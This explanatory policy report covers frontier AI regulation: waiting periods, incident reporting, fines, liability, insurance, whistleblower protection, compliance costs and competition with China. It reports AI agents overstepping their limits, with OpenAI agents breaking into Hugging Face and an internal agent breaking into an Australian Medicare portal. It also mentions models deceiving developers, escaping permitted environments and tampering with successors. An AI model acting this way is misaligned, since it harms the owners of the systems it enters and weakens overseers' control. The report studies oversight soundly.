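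A waiting period also needs careful definitions. Five updates that each improve a model by 10 percent compound to a 61 percent improvement, so the law should compare each version with the last one that completed a wait. The law should also cover checkpoints, or a company could keep a model nominally in training while its researchers used it. And it should bind customers, because otherwise, if Anthropic released a model during its 14-day wait, a competitor could buy access and use it for AI research while Anthropic's own staff could not.

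### Checking compliance, and rivals that do not wait

In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked for help with enforcement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter as a request for tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank), but it did not call for an immediate slowdown. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The signatories know better than most people how fast the work is going, but agreeing on when to use such tools is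 much harder than asking for them.

Checking that a company observes a waiting period should be fairly manageable. The developer would register the date training ended and block its research teams' access to the model. Its systems already record which accounts use which model, and embedded evaluators could compare those records with the code and training data that go into the next model. Work with two purposes would be harder to judge. For example, someone might use the new model to fix a fault in software that both the safety team and the capabilities team rely on. The law could allow a short list of uses, such as safety tests and security repairs, and require the company to log every such use.

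Checking without the company's cooperation is far harder. An outside observer can estimate how much electricity a data centre uses, but not whether its chips are serving customers or designing a new model. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's earlier suggestion of a global mechanism for slowing AI depended on such checks. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the suggestion was "a genuine call to slow down". The 14-day trial is only weak evidence against his view, because by the calculation above it delays Anthropic by at most about a week per model.

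A company that waits when its rivals don't loses part of its lead. Suppose it is 90 days ahead, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A 60-day wait shortens its lead by 20 days per generation, so a rival that never waits catches up during the fifth generation. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last about 19 generations. This helps explain why Anthropic will try 14 days alone but wants a law for anything longer. Häggström replies that a company at risk of destroying the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do. But if a rival is just as likely to cause a disaster, the public gains little when that rival takes the lead. A law would remove the problem between American companies, but not between them and foreign rivals.

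Waiting has some value even if only one developer does it. A faulty model cannot tamper with its successor while the developer keeps it away from that work, and the developer can use the time to look for faults. This protects only the developer's own models, but it works regardless of what other developers do. Two weeks may not be long enough to find anything, however, since Anthropic did not find an incident from January until August.

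## Incident reports, penalties and liability

A company has little reason to obey a safety rule if nobody will find out that it broke the rule, or if the penalty costs less than compliance. Current laws try to expose violations mainly by making developers report incidents, and to deter them by threatening fines. Lawsuits can make carelessness more expensive, and employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports.

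### What counts as an incident

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to report theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that is expert at hacking, the developer would not have to report it until someone got hurt. The bill was originally broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

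OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). By late August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, was asking the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

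| Rule | What developers must report | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that kills or injures someone; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
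| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | New York State | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; serious security breaches; deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for security breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
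| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception as in SB 53 | A new under secretary of commerce; state attorneys general can opt in | None in the sponsor's summary |

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) counts stolen weights and loss of control as incidents even if no one is killed or injured, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified. The November revision adds near misses. It also covers models that deceive their developers, as the July version did in serious cases.

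Reports of near misses are useful because near misses are much more common than disasters. Suppose agents break out of their permitted environments 100 times a year across the industry, and one escape in 200 does serious harm. An agency that receives reports only of serious harm would get one every two years. If it also collected near misses, it would get about 200 in that time and could look for patterns. The law would need to define a near miss narrowly, for example as a model gaining access to a system that nobody had authorised it to use. Otherwise developers would send the agency too many reports of odd but harmless behaviour.

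A reporting duty can also discourage a company from searching its records for incidents, because it would have to report what it found. American aviation offers a partial remedy. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for developers that promptly report their own incidents, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

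California keeps the reports confidential and, from January 2027, will publish an anonymised summary once a year. Confidentiality may make companies more candid. But another developer whose agents have the same fault needs a technical warning within days, so an annual summary will arrive too late.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was working on a task about medical spending, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

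| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email during a daily check | 84 |
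| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have all heard | 92 |

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information. It had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The company apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

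The delay was risky even if the agent did little damage. From mid-August at the latest, OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government server that any attacker might have found, while the people who could repair it were unaware of it.

If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required notice by 15 August, the Code's five-day deadline by 17 August and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August. But even the 72-hour deadline would have cut the time from breach to notice only from 83 days to 57, because OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's breach. It found the breach by reviewing billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face incident. A reporting deadline therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor agents while they run.

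New York's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer has determined that an incident occurred, according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). A company could investigate for a month before reaching a conclusion and still argue that it met the deadline. Starting the 72 hours when the developer reasonably suspects an incident, and allowing a short first report with details to follow, would prevent this.

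These calculations are hypothetical, because none of the rules clearly covered the breach. It injured nobody, so it probably fell outside California's definition. It might qualify as a serious security breach under the Code, but the AI Act largely excludes research models that never reach the market.

A report to California might not have reached Australia either. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The simplest fix would be a separate duty to tell the owner of the affected system directly, through a security contact that someone monitors around the clock.

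### Fines and the deterrence condition

SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $128,000 a minute, so the maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of revenue.

New York planned fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty is up to $1 million per violation per day, so it grows each day a company leaves a violation uncorrected. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, or 11 days of revenue.

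A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If a developer could gain $100 million by skipping a required assessment and releasing a model early, with a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at a one-in-four chance | More than the $100 million gain? |
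|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $250,000 | No |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $750,000 | No |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $30 million | $7.5 million | No |
| EU AI Act, at Anthropic's third-quarter rate | About $2 billion | About $510 million | Yes |

In this example, California's fine would be too small even if the violation were certain to be detected. The state could seek more if it counted several violations, but SB 53 does not specify whether a missing report is one violation or a new one every day. The EU's fine must be proportionate to the offence, so a first offender would probably pay far less than the maximum.

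Small fines can still enforce duties that are cheap to meet and easy to check. If a transparency report costs $200,000 to prepare and anyone can see that it is missing, a $1 million fine is ample. The American fines are weakest when a company has much to gain from a breach that is hard to detect, such as hiding an incident. Companies also worry about publicity. If a court found that a developer had lied about safety, the developer could lose customers worth far more than $1 million. But that threat is weaker when customers have no good alternative or don't care about the rule.

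The FRONTIER Act has a higher penalty, $10 million a day, for violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. A violation is easy to detect if the model is on public sale, but a company making $30 million a day in profit from the model would still make money after paying the fine. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations are therefore likely to deter executives more than the fine does.

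Doubling the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent doubles the expected penalty, just as doubling the fine would. It also helps officials find dangers before they cause harm, but it requires staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the July bill, notes that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts, and that the new bill authorises neither. A law that sets large fines but funds few investigators may deter less than its maximum penalties suggest.

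### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 with its latest releases. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the group is right, this is the kind of breach the statute handles best, because outsiders can check whether a company has published a document.

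California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has concentrated on the agents' break-ins. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it had subpoenaed the company as part of a formal investigation that includes the Hugging Face incident. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* noted reports that the Federal Trade Commission was also likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

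In November Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance, which means an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public safety. A court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it as well as pay. The suit is only weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether existing law can do what SB 53's small fines cannot.

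### Liability after the harm

Victims who sue for negligence have to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, removes that requirement.

A revised EU directive extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

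Strict liability does not make a developer pay in full for damage that exceeds what it can afford, or for attacks that nobody can trace to its model. If victims can trace only one attack in five, the developer pays for a fifth of the damage it causes. Courts could correct for this by multiplying damages by five in the cases they see, if the company can afford it. A law could also make tracing easier by requiring developers to keep records of how customers use their models. Such records do not exist for copies of open-weight models that people run themselves.

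Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something much worse. This would get around the limit on assets, because the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe while the company still existed and had money.

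Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent yearly chance of a $100 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

- The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, or $101 million in total.
- The company expects to pay $1 million for the accident and only $10 million for the catastrophe, because it can lose at most $100 billion.
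- The missing $90 million is the harm that ordinary liability ignores.
- Since the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening, punitive damages of $9 billion for each such accident would add $90 million to the company's expected costs.

The company would then have a financial reason to buy any safeguard that cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Weil's proposal depends on cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which had an identifiable victim and modest damage.

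Weil's proposal faces serious obstacles, though. It would allow punitive damages without the malice or recklessness they normally require. In the example they are 90 times the compensation, but the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times would be constitutional. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, which is as hard for a court as for a regulator. And there may be no smaller case to bring before a catastrophe, because a model's first serious failure could be an epidemic.

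### Compulsory insurance

A law could make developers buy insurance before they release a model. This would guarantee some money for victims, and insurers would have a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities.

Mandatory insurance encourages developers to reduce only the losses it covers. Suppose a developer must carry $10 billion of insurance and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, although the expected harm is $1 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the lower premium would justify spending only about $5 million a year on the safeguard.

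Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. The American nuclear industry partly solves this problem by pooling risk. Each operator carries about $500 million of private cover, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them pay into a common fund, bringing the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator has a reason to care about other plants' safety because it can lose money from their accidents. Five frontier developers that each pledged $20 billion could cover $100 billion of damage, ten times as much as the policy in the example. But the nuclear scheme also caps what operators owe, and a similar cap for AI would leave victims or taxpayers to bear any damage above it.

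Neither liability nor insurance can delay a release when tests find a danger, so they can supplement prior safety rules but not replace them.

### Protection for staff who report dangers

Employees often learn of a problem before any regulator does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

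An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. This is a strong protection, since the company usually controls the evidence about its own motives. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

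OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows another gap. On 9 October 2026, the company said it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni over a "breach of trust" because an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

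The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

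Outsiders cannot tell who is right because OpenAI has not described the alleged violations in detail. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety. But whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could make other staff more guarded with evaluators, who depend on staff for information that is not in the documents.

SB 53's special protection would probably not cover staff who talk to METR, because outside evaluators are not among the people they can safely report to. The June federal draft barred retaliation against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the July bill for giving them no way to report violations. The EU's general whistleblower directive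 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in limited circumstances, people who go public.

A law that relies on outside evaluators should let a developer's staff speak to them about safety without a manager's permission each time. To protect the developer's secrets, the law could limit this to evaluators bound by a duty of confidentiality and let the developer punish staff who share material unrelated to safety. Disputes over whether material relates to safety would still reach the courts, but the developer would have to produce its evidence there.

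## What binding rules would cost, and who would bear it

A safety law costs money even when nobody breaks it. Developers have to write documents, pay evaluators and sometimes delay releases, while governments have to hire staff. Opponents worry even more about indirect effects, arguing that rules will discourage new products, protect the largest companies from competition and help China catch up.

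### The price of compliance

The available figures are forecasts, and most of them concern drafts that later changed. For SB 53, the California Legislature estimated only the state's own costs. The California Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. Those figures date from an earlier draft that sent incident reports to the attorney general instead of the Office of Emergency Services, which now receives them.

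Estimates of what developers would spend come mainly from Rinehart and The Future Society. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart examined a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and that never took effect, and asked several language models to estimate the hours of work it would take. Rinehart did the same for New York's law in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) compared the cost of complying with draft rules for general-purpose models with the cost of building such a model.

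| Rule | Estimated cost to one developer | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | About 333 hours a year, if 15 companies shared the total of 5,000 | Commerce Department |
| The same rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Language models, for Rinehart |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 draft | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year | Language models, for Rinehart |
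| EU duties for general-purpose models, 2023 draft | 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the cost of building a model | The Future Society |

None of these figures is very reliable. Industry groups told the Commerce Department that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office found one official estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The language models' estimates were also guesses, and they were based on a draft of RAISE that required outside audits, which the final law does not.

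Even the highest figures are small for a frontier developer. At $300 an hour, 2,810 hours cost $843,000, which Anthropic earned in less than seven minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For a model that costs $1 billion to build, the European range is $700,000 to $13.4 million. Paperwork would become a serious burden on companies of this size only if the estimates were too low by a factor of 100.

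Much larger estimates also circulate, but they concern a different part of the EU's AI Act, the 2021 proposal's rules for high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reported the best-known estimate, that compliance would cost 17% of total AI investment. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS (2021), the research centre that led the Commission's study, objected to how the Center had used its work. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain, but only a company without one would pay the full amount.

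Rules that require more than documents cost more. Anthropic plans to spend at least $200 million a year on its evaluation partnership with Accenture, or about 0.3 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Waiting can cost far more, as much as $6 billion in the earlier example of a 60-day review. Legislators who want to limit the cost of a law should therefore focus much more on the length of reviews than on the number of forms.

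The developers' shareholders bear these costs at first. If every frontier developer faces the same costs, customers will probably pay much of them through higher prices, though free open-weight models limit how far prices can rise. Taxpayers fund the regulator unless the law provides otherwise. In New York, developers will fund the new oversight office through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If that office costs $2 million a year, as California expected for its own enforcement, and eight developers split the cost equally, each will pay $250,000 a year.

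### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

A rule that is cheap to follow can still do damage if it discourages people from making new products. The best-known evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2 percent.

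A developer launches an app if it expects to earn more than the app costs to make. GDPR raised the cost because developers had to rewrite privacy policies and get legal advice. It also lowered revenue by restricting the use of personal data for advertising. Suppose an app costs $10,000 to make and should earn $12,000. If the law adds $1,500 to the cost and takes $1,000 off the revenue, the developer expects to lose $500 and drops the project.

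The apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm. The greater loss was the apps that developers never launched, because nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as sharply as the total. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, not counting any gain in privacy.

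The study has no proper control group, because GDPR covers any app that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever its developer is, and so affected almost every app. New apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which suggests that Google's own policies were not the cause, but a general slowdown in the app business could have contributed. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. Developers who had gone out of business could not answer, so the true shares may be higher.

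The result applies only weakly to frontier developers. GDPR covered hobbyists whose apps earned almost nothing, while the American frontier laws put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that spends $1 billion on a model and expects to earn $1.2 billion will still build it if compliance adds $13.4 million.

The study is more relevant to a start-up about to train its first frontier model, since nobody can predict which start-up will have the next important idea either. That unpredictability is a strong reason to exempt new companies from the heavier duties until their models are dangerous. The study also applies to the thousands of small firms that build products on frontier models. A safety law would not regulate these firms, but if it delayed a new model, some of them would have to delay their products too.

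### Regulatory capture

Regulation can also help the companies it covers. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Large companies can benefit most simply through fixed costs. A duty that costs every developer $50 million a year takes about 0.07 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million. Anthropic gains overall if the duty weakens smaller rivals enough to bring it more than $50 million in extra profit. A large company may also persuade the regulator to adopt the company's own tests as the standard, so that only its competitors have to rebuild their procedures.

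David Sacks, the Trump adviser and venture capitalist, has made this charge most prominently. He called Dario Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. In October he had criticised the bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress because it treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. He said that, as written, the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

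Sacks has a point about the threshold, since a well-funded start-up could afford to cross it. But "most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration. Even the high end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 2028 is about 300 models above the threshold worldwide, and a spending test would exempt most start-ups.

Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Liability is harder than an approval system for one company to shape to its advantage, because a judge or jury applies it after the harm. But it works badly for the largest disasters, because no developer could pay for the damage.

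People who want regulation share some of the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for stronger public control of the rules.

Privacy law provides some evidence that regulation can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 leading websites in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after GDPR took effect, the sites' use of outside technology vendors fell by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. However, Janßen and colleagues report that an earlier version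 of this research found the drop in vendor use was temporary.

The lobbying record is mostly evidence against regulatory capture, because an industry that expected to profit from these rules would have had little reason to fight them. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all opposed SB 53. New York's sponsors described "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" to the RAISE Act. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed the Great American AI Act, the federal draft of June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

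Support from Anthropic's rivals is harder to interpret. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal, and they would be unlikely to do so if they thought it would let Anthropic dominate the market. But the rules could benefit all the leading companies at the expense of newcomers. By December the response was less favourable, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for his plan outside Anthropic.

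A rule can be good for the public even if its author profits from it, so legislators should ask how each provision affects newcomers. Several designs would limit the advantage to large companies:

| How a rule could favour large developers | A design that limits it |
|---|---|
| Every developer pays the same fixed cost | Scale duties and fees to spending on AI |
| The official tests copy one company's methods | Have a public agency choose the tests, and accept other methods that give equally good evidence |
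| Large companies hire all the qualified evaluators | Have the agency assign evaluators and reserve some for new companies |
| Officials hope for jobs at the companies they regulate | Bar them from taking such jobs for a year or two |

### China and open-weight models

An American law can bind American developers and foreign companies that do business in the United States. It could also stop American cloud providers from hosting a particular model. It cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights on a server abroad, or make people delete copies they have already downloaded. If such a model could do everything a regulated American model could, the American safeguards would protect hardly anyone from a determined attacker.

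On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap may be longer for the most worrying abilities, such as hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October.

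The value of a three-month lead depends on what people can do with the time. Suppose an American model can find flaws in widely used software, and its safeguards keep criminals from using it that way. If defenders use the model to fix a fifth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, they will have fixed 49 percent of the original total if an open-weight model catches up after three months, and 77 percent if it takes six and a half. Safeguards on closed models therefore help considerably against hacking, provided that defenders get early access and act on what they find.

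The same lead is worth less against biological weapons, because three months is too short to prepare a population for an unknown virus. The safeguards would mainly postpone the danger. If unrestricted access to a model with a particular biological skill would cause $40 billion of expected harm a year, a three-month delay would avoid a one-time $10 billion of harm for each such skill. That would justify a fairly expensive safeguard, but governments would still need other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

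Regulation could also shorten the American lead over China. If the best American model is 90 days ahead and a review takes 60 days, the model will go on sale only 30 days before a Chinese equivalent appears. A 14-day review would leave 76 days. The lead may shrink by less than this, because developers of open-weight models can learn from the answers of released American models, so delaying an American release may also delay them. The American company can also continue its research during the review. Competition with China is a good argument for keeping reviews short, but a much weaker argument for having none.

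If Washington had blocked Ergo, an American open-weight model, over an ability that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro already had, attackers would have used Kimi instead, and so would American businesses that wanted to run a model on their own computers. The legal test should therefore be whether publishing a model's weights would add to the danger from models that people can already download. This test would be strict for a model at the frontier and lenient for one six months behind.

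China also regulates its developers, which often wait longer for approval than they would under most of the American reviews being discussed. But China's rules mainly concern what chatbots tell the mainland public, so they do little to stop a company from publishing a model abroad that is good at hacking.

An agreement between the United States and China could cover models that American law cannot. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. An agreement to test models before publishing their weights would be particularly valuable, because neither country can recall the other's models. But the talks have produced no specific commitments, so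 they are not yet a reason to expect such an agreement.

### State laws and pre-emption

Companies also object to following many different state laws. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. The order also called for a federal law to override state AI laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

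Members of Congress then proposed a bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate how people use AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The sponsors said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce.

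Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum standard for state AI laws into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act kept the three-year suspension, and the Senate draft that Stan described would also override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act outlined in November would instead let states keep or pass stricter rules.

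State laws on frontier AI differ less than critics suggest. CSIS found that frontier AI rules in different places share four main elements: a safety framework, public disclosure, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. New York amended its law to match California's more closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and the power to write further rules. The law firm Wiley called the result "another unique state standard" in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that meets New York's reporting deadline will also meet California's.

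Suppose complying with one state's law takes 2,000 hours of work a year, and 80 percent of that work also counts in every other state. Each additional state then adds 400 hours, so complying in 20 states takes 9,600 hours, or about five full-time employees. That would inconvenience a frontier developer but hardly threaten its business.

If ten states could each block a model's release, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly holding up a safe one, a safe model would have about a 40 percent chance of being held up in at least one state. Companies would also have trouble keeping a model out of one state while selling it in the others. The case for a single national authority is therefore strong for approvals and blocking orders, but fairly weak for reports and safety frameworks.

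Pre-emption could also leave developers without binding frontier rules for a time, because states have passed the only such laws in the United States. This would happen if a federal law suspended the state laws immediately but its own duties began 18 months later. Congress could avoid the gap by overriding each state duty only when an equivalent federal one takes effect. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the midterm elections have made a federal standard more likely but won't stop state laws from varying.

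### Public opinion

Polls consistently find large majorities in favour of AI safety rules. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91 percent of Americans said they wanted guardrails, but "guardrails" could mean almost anything. A more specific YouGov poll in January 2025 found that 87 percent of Britons would support a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. YouGov ran that poll for Control AI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on the technology.

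That question did not mention any downside. In a 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with competition against China, Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. In the same survey, 72 percent said independent experts should carry out safety tests, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

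Support can fall sharply when a question emphasises the drawbacks. In a 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, described California's SB 1047 as a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. A clear majority supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, told its own respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, could impose millions of dollars in fines on small businesses and might drive companies out of California. More of them opposed it than supported it. The public evidently likes the idea of mandatory testing, but we can learn little from these polls about how long people would wait for a new model or how much more they would pay for it.
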